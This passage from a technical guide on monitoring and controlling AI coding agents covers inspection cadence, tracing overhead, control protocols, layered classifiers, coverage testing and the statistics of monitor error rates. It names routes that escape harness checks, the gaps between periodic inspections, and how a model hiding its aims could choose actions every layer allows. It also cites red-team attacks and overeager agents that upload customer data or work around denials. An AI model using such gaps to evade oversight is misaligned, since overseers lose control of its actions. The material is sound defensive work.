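| Monitoring | Tasks solved | Inspections per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 0 | 1.42 million |
| Advice only, every 5 steps | 34.0% | 10.1 | 1.75 million |
| Cadence's responses, every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
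| Cadence's responses, every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
| Cadence's responses, every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |
| Cadence with adaptive timing | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |

Adaptive timing solved about as many tasks as inspection every five steps, with roughly a quarter fewer inspections, so it mainly saved money. The improvement over advice alone came largely from Cadence's ability to discard a bad action. Inspecting every three steps solved slightly more tasks, but the difference could be due to chance.

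On a second agent, Cadence raised the share of solved tasks from 24.0% to 39.7%. A rule-based monitor reached 35.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Part of Cadence's benefit may come from a stronger model advising a weaker one. When the agent ran on GPT-5-mini, the share rose only from 48.3% to 53.0%, and token use went up by about a third.

Wink and Cadence mostly help agents finish their tasks, and neither system's test measured how well it prevents harm. Periodic inspection is a poor defence against a single irreversible action, because the action can run between inspections. If each of the export agent's five steps were one action, Cadence's first inspection would happen to fall on the fifth, the public upload. Had the agent skipped its second attempt at the internal server, the upload would have been the fourth action and run without inspection. After a long healthy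 stretch, up to 19 actions can pass between inspections. A team can use adaptive timing to decide how often to reread the run, but it should trigger checks on dangerous actions based on what those actions do.

### What tracing adds

Recording events takes little time compared with having a model judge them. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), attaching eight monitors to a tool call added less than a millisecond. Those monitors returned a verdict immediately, so the figure covers only the delay from the software that connects them, not the time a real monitor needs to decide.

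Tracing system calls adds more overhead because a single command can make thousands of them. Tether uses strace, a standard tool that stops a program at each system call and passes control to a separate tracer. Sistla and colleagues say the overhead slowed their experiments, but they didn't measure it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) explains that eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, can be much faster because it avoids switching between the program and a tracer at each call.

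*ActPlane* uses eBPF. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's recorded actions, and 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel, which involves far more work with files and processes. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. Opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, so a program that opened 100,000 files would run about 1.3 seconds longer. These tests triggered no rules, so the results don't include the time needed to handle a violation.

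*Agent-Warden* (2026), another eBPF tracer, added 0.2% to 3.5% overhead in a test that repeatedly started programs and wrote, read and renamed files. At these rates, most teams can trace every run and save their budget for the models and people who interpret the results.

### Which actions should wait

According to Vorwerck, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each tool call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. He chose this approach after weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

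For irreversible actions, a full check should be stricter than the usual two-stage check, whose reasoning stage sometimes overturns correct blocks. A team can run both stages on every irreversible action and ask a person if either one flags the action. This causes more false alarms, but a team can tolerate them if irreversible actions are rare.

The table sorts actions by how hard they are to undo. If a team is unsure whether it could reverse an action's effects, it should move that action down a row.

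| Kind of action | Examples in the export repair | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible: someone can restore the earlier state quickly | Editing the script under version control; writing a temporary file | No wait; an asynchronous monitor reads the run |
| Costly: someone can undo it, but only with hours of work or disruption to others | Restarting a shared database; overwriting another department's report | Fast check, with reasoning if it raises a flag |
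| Irreversible: nobody can reliably undo it | Uploading customer data to a public site; deleting the orders table and its backups | Full check, with a person deciding if either stage objects; no verdict means no action |

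## Joining the checks into one procedure

Once a team knows which actions should wait for a check, it still has to decide what happens when a check flags an action, and which check takes precedence when two give different results. A control protocol is a procedure, fixed in advance, that specifies which actions run, which go to a reviewer, who the reviewer is, and what happens after a flag. Without one, a warning about the export agent's public upload might go unread in a log until morning.

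### A procedure for the export repair

The procedure below mostly combines parts that Claude Code, Codex and OpenAI's internal monitoring already use. It assumes the company has approved two addresses (the database and the internal file server) and marked the finished report as a secret file.

1. *Inspect the files.* A separate program reads the project's hooks, skills and settings before the session starts. It also reads the export script together with its settings file, and does so again after every edit. If the script contains the database password, it doesn't run, and the agent gets the finding and a chance to fix it.
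2. *Confine the run.* All code runs in a sandbox that can write only to the project folder and connect only to the two approved addresses. Actions within these limits run without review. Deleting the orders table would fall within them too, so the agent's database account can only read.
3. *Check requests to leave.* Any other connection, and any change outside the folder, becomes a request. Fixed rules decide first. If none applies, a model compares the request with what the engineer asked for. If the model returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.
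4. *Watch the sequence.* After each event, a monitor updates a few stored facts, such as whether the run has read the report and how many uploads have failed. Once the run has read the report, the monitor blocks every unlisted address, whatever the model in the previous step decided.
5. *Respond.* After a denial, the agent gets the reason and continues. After three denials in a row, the harness pauses the run and asks the engineer. If the agent pursues a denied upload by another route, the harness ends the session and withdraws its passwords.
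6. *Review the result.* The engineer compares the edits with the request before the script goes back into nightly service.

Under this procedure, the agent can repair the script and try the internal server twice without interrupting anyone. Its attempt to reach the file-sharing site becomes a request, which is denied because the site isn't on the list of approved addresses. Without that list, either the model or the monitor could still have blocked the upload. The agent's best remaining option is to report that the export works again but the server refuses the file. The engineer needs to know that anyway, since the agent may not be able to fix the server.

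Claude Code decides in a similar order, applying fixed rules first and the classifier last. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier also reviews connection requests from the sandbox. It reuses an approval for an address only until new content enters the conversation. This suits the export case, because a previously harmless address may no longer be harmless once the agent has handled customer data.

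Claude Code's rules also come in several strengths, which Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* documents. The rules in this table are invented.

| Rule for the export repair | Form | Who can lift it during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Never run the file-sharing site's upload tool | Fixed denial | Nobody |
| Ask before sending the repaired script to the shared repository | Fixed request for approval | The engineer, each time |
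| Don't restart the shared database | Block in the classifier's instructions | The engineer, by naming that exact action |

In the last form, one developer's exception can cancel a block meant for the whole company, because Claude Code combines the entries that administrators and developers write and lets exceptions override ordinary blocks. A fixed denial in the centrally managed settings avoids this. The classifier ignores any such entries in the project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise add its own exceptions.

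### What can follow a flag

The response that takes the least effort is to deny the action with a reason and let the agent continue. In Claude Code, the denial includes an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In OpenAI's internal use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues found that the agent reached an acceptable solution on its own after more than half of denials.

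In most Claude Code sessions, an agent whose action is blocked now receives only the words "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores the action's severity instead of writing an explanation. This may make agents less likely to comply, since agents in the ActPlane tests complied far more often when a refusal explained the rule. A team that writes its own check can have it return the rule.

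Letting the agent continue also gives it more attempts. If a check misses 17% of harmful actions and errs independently each time, the chance that at least one of three harmful attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. An identical retry adds less risk because it will probably get the same verdict. A different command with the same effect is closer to an independent attempt, which is one reason to limit the number of denials an agent can receive.

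Auto mode pauses after three denials in a row or 20 in total. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, but the total keeps accumulating through the session until it reaches 20. If the user approves the action in question, auto mode resumes.

False alarms would rarely reach these limits if they were independent. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect 20 mistaken denials, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely. But mistakes with the same cause tend to repeat. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. The person who gets the question should therefore check the settings as well as the agent. If the agent needs the blocked address throughout the task, adding it to the trusted systems fixes the problem. For a single intended action, the user can state the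 intent and let the agent retry.

In the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent now keeps working, so it can keep trying. A team that prefers the earlier behaviour could attach a hook to denials and have a separate program count the denials and end the run. The hook receives the exact input of each blocked action. Codex still interrupts the agent at its own limits. It also reports a timed-out review separately from a denial and notes that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

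Asking a person makes sense when only that person has the missing fact, such as whether finance may receive the report another way. The testers' approval of planted commands suggests that such questions should be rare. Each question should include the effect of the action, here that anyone with the link could download customer orders, and the fact that the internal server has refused the file twice.

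A pause keeps the run intact while someone reads the record. It suits the monitor that watches the sequence, which may flag a run because of several steps that each look harmless. The harness should suspend any running command as well as the agent's next action.

Ending the session is appropriate when the agent has exposed a password or keeps working around a denial. The harness should then stop any background programs and withdraw the session's passwords. Restarting the agent without checking the files that later sessions load may bring the problem back. Anthropic warns that text planted in an agent's lasting memory or standing instructions returns each time the agent starts.

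The remaining option is to record the flag for later. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how leading AI companies do this with agents they use internally. A monitoring model flags transcripts, then people judge them and choose a response. Even for reversible actions, later review works less well when the record looks normal. Anthropic inspects tool results during the run, despite the delay, because once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

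### When one agent hands work to another

Claude Code's agent can pass part of its task to a sub-agent, a separate agent that works on that part and returns its results. This can make an unauthorised action look authorised, because the main agent's instruction appears in the sub-agent's record where the user's message would otherwise be. If the export agent instructs a sub-agent to put the report somewhere the engineer can download it, a classifier that receives only the sub-agent's record would find what looks like a clear order from the user.

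Auto mode therefore checks the work at three points:

1. Before the sub-agent starts, the classifier judges the task description. The main agent's record still shows that the agent chose this task and the engineer didn't, so the classifier can block the handover.
2. While the sub-agent works, each of its actions goes through the same rules as the main agent's. Claude Code ignores any looser permission mode in the sub-agent's own settings.
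3. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions. If it finds a problem, Claude Code puts a security warning in front of the results but still returns them.

The return check is meant to protect the main agent from results that planted text may have influenced while the sub-agent was running. It can't undo anything the sub-agent has already done. Anthropic also warns against trusting a sub-agent's report more than the web pages behind it merely because the report comes from inside the system. Claude Code releases before 2.1.178 lack the check before the sub-agent starts, so teams should also confirm which version they run.

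### What two layers miss together

Suppose one layer is auto mode's classifier, with its March miss rate of 17% and false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The second layer has an assumed miss rate of 20% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%. If either layer can stop an action, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it:

joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *P*(second layer misses | first layer missed),

where *m*₁ is the first layer's miss rate and the other factor is the second layer's miss rate on the cases that got past the first.

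If the errors are independent, that factor is 20%, and the joint miss rate is 0.17 × 0.20, or 3.4%. If the second layer misses everything the first one misses, the joint rate is still 17%. The table shows the range for 1,000 harmful actions, of which the first layer lets 170 through.

| How the errors overlap | Of those 170, missed by the second layer too | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same action | 0 | 0% |
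| Independently | 34 | 3.4% |
| On half of the first layer's misses | 85 | 8.5% |
| On all of the first layer's misses | 170 | 17% |

A second layer's overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to its value. A layer that misses 40% of all harmful actions but only 10% of those the classifier missed would lower the joint miss rate to 1.7%.

Overlap between the two layers' errors slightly reduces false alarms, but it can cancel the whole benefit of the second layer for misses. If the second layer also blocks every harmless action that the first one blocks, the combined false-alarm rate is 1%. If the two never block the same harmless action, it is 1.4%. Independent errors give 1 − 0.996 × 0.99, which is also about 1.4%.

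With 10 harmful actions in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the first layer alone stops about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. The two layers together would stop eight to ten harmful actions and 100 to 140 harmless ones. The second layer is worth adding if it also catches the customer report and the mistaken denials go back to the agent instead of the engineer.

A team could instead stop an action only when both layers flag it. The false alarm rate would then be at most 0.4%, but the combined miss rate would be at least 20%, and about 34% if the layers' errors were independent. Auto mode combines its own two stages this way, which is why adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms but raised misses.

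These calculations require rates for the same unit, so a team can't combine Tether's rates per run with Anthropic's rates per action.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives a rare measurement of how errors overlap. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands (11.0%), and the testers missed 910 (86.4%). If their errors were independent, about 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, but both missed the same 110 (10.4%). The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, while their average rate would predict about 16. The testers and the model tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous to both.

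### Making the errors less alike

Layers that receive different information share fewer reasons to fail. Auto mode pairs its classifier with a separate scan of the tool results that the agent is about to read. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the scan still passes it to the agent but adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and return to the user's request.

Planted text can cause harm only if it gets past the scan and then leads the agent to propose an action that the classifier judges both safe and consistent with the user's request. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send a project's passwords to an outside address for "validation". Even if the scan misses the instruction, the classifier still receives both the command to send the passwords and the user's request, which did not include sending them.

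It is hard to measure how much the combination adds. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models resisted almost every attempt by themselves, which left little for the scan and the classifier to prevent.

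The two layers also share a weakness, because both assume the user's messages accurately state what the user wants. That assumption failed in Anthropic's phishing exercise, but network and file limits don't depend on it. When a team adds a layer, it should identify the new layer's assumptions and check whether the existing layers already rely on them.

Using different models for the agent and the reviewer can also help, since two copies of one model that read the same record will probably misread the same vague consent. An agent that runs on Sonnet 5, the default model for Claude Code's classifier, may have the same blind spots as the classifier. OpenAI puts more weight on separating the roles. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. Separating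 the roles removes one source of error, but the agent and the reviewer could still both misunderstand what a command does.

Checks at different points in the run use different evidence, even when they run on the same model. Action checks and reasoning monitors also complement each other. As Anthropic points out, a model that conceals its reasoning may still propose an action that breaks a rule, and another model's reasoning may reveal the purpose of actions that look harmless. Reasoning monitors are less useful when the reasoning is less informative, and AISI's tests suggest that reasoning is becoming less informative.

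Layers can still exchange facts. Claude Code lets a developer's hook attach a note to a tool result for the classifier, so the harness could report that the run has read customer data and that the server has refused two uploads. Fixed code should write the note from a short list of facts. If it copied text from the results, planted instructions could reach the classifier again. Passing on facts is also safer than passing on verdicts, because a reviewer that learns another layer has approved an action may give that approval too much weight and repeat the other layer's mistake.

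### A model that deliberately hides its aims

The 3.4% figure assumes that harmful actions arise independently of the checks. That is roughly true of an overeager agent, whose choice of the file-sharing site doesn't depend on whether the classifier is likely to miss it. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. A model that hid its aims could choose actions it expected every layer to allow. The layers would then miss the same actions, and their average error rates would no longer predict the combined result.

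Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against such a model. The model could submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They call for other monitoring and evaluation alongside Auto-review, including monitoring of the model's reasoning. *Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf and colleagues, 2026) found that production action checks failed to block over 55% of attacks by an adversarial agent.

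A team that takes this possibility seriously should rely less on judging requests and more on limiting the agent's data and permissions. If the export agent works on a copy of the orders without customer names, and its database account can't delete anything, then it can't see those names and the table stays intact, however convincing its requests are. This protection lasts only as long as the sandbox and the account's limits hold.

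## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

A limit or rule that seems sound in design may still have gaps, so a team should test the whole arrangement before relying on it to oversee an agent. The team should first test coverage, meaning which of the agent's actions reach each check, because a check's error rates describe only those actions.

### Which actions reach a check

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure coverage. It runs 15 fixed actions through a real harness and compares the control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. The sensor is needed because an action that goes around the control leaves no entry in the control's own log. An action counts as checked if the control made a decision about it, bypassed if it took effect without one, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as a closed network, stopped it.

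The table lists the eight placements compared. The middle column shows how many of the 15 routes each placement should always check, according to an analysis of the designs.

| Where the control sits | Routes it should check | What it checked in the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway to tool services reached over HTTP, the web's protocol | 1 | Calls to those services |
| The same gateway, with direct network access closed | 1 | The same calls; the closed network stopped both direct connections |
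| Gateway to all tool services, with direct network access closed | 3 | Calls to a local tool service as well |
| The harness's own permission rules | 5 | Both kinds of tool call |
| Harness rules plus a gateway | 5 | Both kinds of tool call |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | Both kinds of tool call |
| Kernel | 13 | Seven of the 15 actions, none of them tool calls |

Five routes escape every placement above the kernel:

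- file and network operations that the harness performs directly
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- background programs that outlive the command that started them
- requests that a tool service sends back to the harness

Combining a gateway with the harness's rules gives the checks more information but closes none of these routes. A kernel monitor can cover them, although it may not detect a scheduled job until the job runs. It still receives file paths and addresses but not the user's request.

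The runs tested only four routes: the harness's direct operations, direct network connections, and the two kinds of tool call. The first of the five escapes therefore comes from a test, while the other four follow from the analysis. The kernel product covered less than a control in its position could, because it had no way to intercept tool calls and missed one type of network message. It also failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel. Even full coverage wouldn't guarantee correct verdicts, since an action counts as checked even if the control wrongly allows it.

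Scheduled jobs matter for the nightly export because, if the agent added the public upload to the script and left it for the scheduler to run, the upload would not pass through any check in the harness. The inspection after each edit might catch it, and so might a network limit that also covers the nightly run.

A team can copy the method on a small scale by preparing a harmless stand-in for each route, such as connecting to an unlisted test address the company owns or scheduling a job for five minutes later. The team then compares the check's log with the operating system's. Guardscope first tries an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the control refuses it and records the refusal. Without this step, a control that had started but wasn't yet enforcing its rules would appear to have gaps everywhere.

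Gaps in coverage can add a lot to the miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to manage software systems. Of the 253 resulting actions that changed something, 93 never reached auto mode's classifier because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Overall, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

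### What different test cases can show

A miss rate depends on the cases tested, and Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate from March, because their test used a different kind of work.

Ordinary traffic is the best source of examples for measuring false alarms. It contains the commands, projects and vague requests that appear in use, and a team can easily collect thousands of examples. It's a poor source for measuring missed harmful actions when those actions are rare. If ten actions in 10,000 are harmful, a team would have to label 50,000 actions to find about 50 harmful ones.

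Real incidents show how agents go wrong when nobody is trying to make them fail, but there are few such incidents, and someone has to notice each one. They also become outdated, since a newer model may make different mistakes.

Synthetic cases can supply the rare, severe actions. OpenAI measured Auto-review's approvals on internal traffic but its misses on synthetic cases because, as Trębacz and colleagues explain, ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous situations. However, an invented case can give away the answer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem in tests of whether agents overstep on harmless tasks. If the prompt states what the agent may do, the agent only has to match its actions to that text instead of working out the limits itself. Tests of a check can have the same problem. The instruction "Repair the export, but send nothing outside the company" would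 make the public upload easy to block, but a real engineer would probably write only "Repair the export."

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Remedios and colleagues report that this raised the question of whether a blocking monitor should step in when the agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Test labels therefore need to specify the last moment at which a block still counts, or a monitor that blocks the change later but still in time will be marked as having missed it.

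A monitor that has to interrupt a run also needs testing on records that stop partway. In *HINTBench* (2026), the best model scored about 80 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall when given complete records. When the records ended just after the first risky action, the best score was 64, and the model with that score tended to judge unfinished runs safe.

### How much 52 cases can show

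The range of about 9% to 30% given earlier for Anthropic's miss rate on 52 real overeager actions is a 95% confidence interval: if a team drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For *n* cases with an observed miss rate *p*, and *z* = 1.96, the interval used there, called the Wilson interval, is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²] ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

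For the same nine misses, the more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], gives 7% to 28%. It fails badly when a test finds no misses, because it gives a range of 0% to 0% however few cases there were. For no misses in 52, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals from the familiar formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

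The same uncertainty applies to combined layers. The joint miss rate of 3.4% calculated earlier for two independent layers becomes a range of about 2% to 6%, even if the second layer's miss rate is known exactly. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is more precise because it came from 10,000 actions, which gives an interval of only about 0.3% to 0.5%.

Estimating the miss rate to within five percentage points would take roughly 220 incidents. Even a check that missed nothing would have to be tested on 73 harmful actions to bring the upper end of the interval for its miss rate below 5%. Large samples still leave some uncertainty. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier finds 264 of 300 relevant texts, a recall of 88%, with an interval of 84% to 91%.

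Small samples also make it hard to set a threshold. Ray used half of 35 harmful examples at a time to set blocking thresholds for 23 models, aiming to keep each model's expected miss rate on similar cases below 5%. With 17 or 18 examples, the method can guarantee a rate that low only by blocking everything, which it did for every model. A limit of 10% was achievable, but one of the better models then blocked 78% of the harmless items.

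These intervals account only for sampling error, and they assume that the cases are independent. Ten rewordings of one incident are not independent, so they count as closer to one case than to ten.

### Outside tests and flagged sessions

After its first round of tests on auto mode, Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never received. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

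The held-out result is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the particular attacks it had received. The fall from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence because it includes those attacks. If the held-out set had also started at 12%, the two changes would have left a miss rate of about 8% there. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. The lack of a new false-alarm rate is a problem here too.

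Trajectory Labs' August 2026 finding of no successes in 720 prompt injection attempts also leaves some doubt. If all the attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate against a model could be as high as about 0.5%. If the ten repeats of each scenario always turned out alike, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit would be about 5%. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to the tested models but not tailored to them.

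Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, works 80% of the time. Both results can be right, because a fixed set of scenarios measures resistance only to those scenarios, and someone who is free to keep looking may find an attack that the set doesn't include.

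Anthropic's comparison used real flagged sessions rather than invented attacks, but its results depend on which sessions were selected, and all of them came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. The shares reported earlier, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, include only unrequested harm with a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database.

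These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, and the safety systems flagged all 63 in both. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The bias could just as well run the other way and hide a larger benefit from auto mode. Grading a random sample of all sessions in each mode would remove this bias, but not the effect of users choosing their own mode.

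The grading adds another source of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on a model's raw scores produce too many false positives, even when the model agrees closely with people. The remedy is to have people grade a random subset too, and to correct the full result using the gap between their scores and the model's. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. Estimating the correction separately for each mode would be sensible for flagged sessions, because the model may grade one mode more harshly than the other.

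### How blocking changes the run

Many published error rates come from recorded runs, where the check judges each action but the agent never receives the verdict. In live use, a blocked agent can try something else. Ray describes two hypothetical systems whose agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, so the check has the same error rates on both. After a block, one agent stops, while the other proposes a new harmful action. The second system therefore needs more intervention to stay safe, but no amount of data from runs without blocking could reveal this difference.

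Recorded runs are a fair test of a check that ends the run as soon as it blocks something, because, as *SafeMCP* (2026) notes, such a check only truncates the recorded run. Auto mode and Auto-review usually return a refusal and let the agent continue, so they also need live tests to show what the agent does after a refusal.

*OSGuard* (2026) tests the same check on prepared cases and in live runs. On prepared cases, it scores the check's verdict on a single action. In live runs, an agent whose action is blocked gets the reason and proposes another action from the same point. If the check approves none of its proposals within a fixed number of attempts, the run ends and counts as a failed task.

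A paired rerun runs each task once with the check and once without it. Ray did this on 389 tasks with two checks, each built on a small language model. With the stricter check, 34 tasks had a successful attack only when the check was off, and five only when it was on. With the lighter check, the counts were 29 and 22. The comparison leaves out tasks that turned out the same both times, and the rest should split about evenly if the check makes no difference. A split of 34 to 5 would almost never happen by chance, but 29 to 22 easily could. Someone who counted only prevented attacks would credit the lighter check with 29, although the net reduction was seven.

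The stricter check also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. In a larger set of 949 runs per condition, the check blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The lighter check blocked 12% of calls and left the share almost unchanged, at 24.3%.

Where an agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next, it's better to run each task several times. Chance alone can produce attacks that succeed only with a check on, which Ray takes as proof that blocking changed what the agents did. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) ran each of 100 coding tasks three times with their guard and three times without it, starting every run from a fresh copy of the same project with identical permissions. Their guard only gives the agent written advice and blocks nothing, but the same test design would suit an action check. Reviewers found abnormal behaviour in 69.0% of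 runs without the guard and 26.7% with it, while completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Each task included a step meant to provoke a mistake, so the rates of abnormal behaviour would be far too high as estimates for everyday work.

In a live test, the agent carries out any action that the checks miss, so the team needs fake data and stand-in services, such as invented customer orders and a copy of the file-sharing site on its own network.

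### Testing one layer at a time

Developers often measure a layer's contribution by switching it off and counting the decisions that change. That count depends on what happens to the actions the layer would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) demonstrate this in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* using BARBICAN, their research group's four-layer filter for tool calls. The early layers send borderline inputs to a small model, which received 7,453 of 25,000 test prompts. Switching the model off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on the definition of "off".

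When the researchers instead left the model in place and replaced its answer with a constant, they found that its answers could affect at most 152 decisions. All 152 were attacks that an answer of "harmless" would have let through. BARBICAN blocked nearly all the other borderline inputs whatever the model answered, so the model could never prevent a harmless prompt from being blocked by mistake. Using a much stronger model therefore made almost no difference. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences, of which 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their contributions, and none by replacing a part's answers with a constant.

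The procedure for the export repair could mislead a tester in the same way. It blocks a request if the classifier returns no verdict, so switching the classifier off would let nothing harmful through and make the classifier appear useless. A tester would learn more by leaving the classifier on and making it return the same verdict every time, as in this invented test with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions.

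| Classifier's answer | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Its real verdict | 4 | 6 |
| Always "allow" | 20 | 2 |
| Always "block" | 0 | 90 |

The other layers stop 80 harmful actions by themselves. The classifier stops 16 of the remaining 20 but adds four false alarms. The joint miss rate depends on the classifier's miss rate on those 20, which is 20%. If the two constant answers had given identical results, the classifier's verdict would have had no effect, and a better model wouldn't help until the team changed the rules around it.

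Two modes of a product can differ in several safeguards at once. In Trajectory Labs' test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the reviewer alone.

### Signs of failure in use

Test results go out of date when the model, the harness or the company's systems change. Remedios and colleagues expect to repeat such tests when developers release a new version of a monitor or when models become riskier. Between tests, a team has to rely on what it observes in daily use.

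To interpret a change in the number of denials, someone has to read a sample of them. OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how many requests the reviewer approves and rejects, how long reviews take, how often users override them, and which commands frequently need review. A rise in denials might mean that the agent has started to overstep, or only that the company has renamed a server and nobody has updated the list of approved addresses. Small changes mean little. If a team averages seven denials a week and they occur independently, chance alone would usually produce anything from two to 13. A sudden fall also deserves attention, because actions may have stopped reaching the check.

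Checks weaken as users add broad exceptions to their settings files. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any code written in a general-purpose language such as Python. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself without restrictions. A team can search its settings files for such rules every week and give each exception an owner and an expiry date.

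A monitor's error rates don't show whether anyone reads its flags, so a team should also record how long each flag waits and how many are never opened. It can test the process from flag to response by deliberately triggering a flag, for instance by having an agent read a fake customer report and then contact the company's own test address. If nobody has responded by the next morning, a more accurate monitor won't solve the problem.

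The most worrying sign is an incident that the monitor missed and only a person noticed. Counting such incidents gives a rough miss rate. If people independently found 12 incidents in a quarter and the monitor had flagged nine of them, its miss rate on incidents of that kind would be 25%, with an interval from about 9% to 53%. The team should find out whether the three missed actions ever reached a check, because a gap in coverage needs a different fix from a wrong verdict. It can then add them to its tests, as OpenAI did with the incidents that led it to pause its long-running model.
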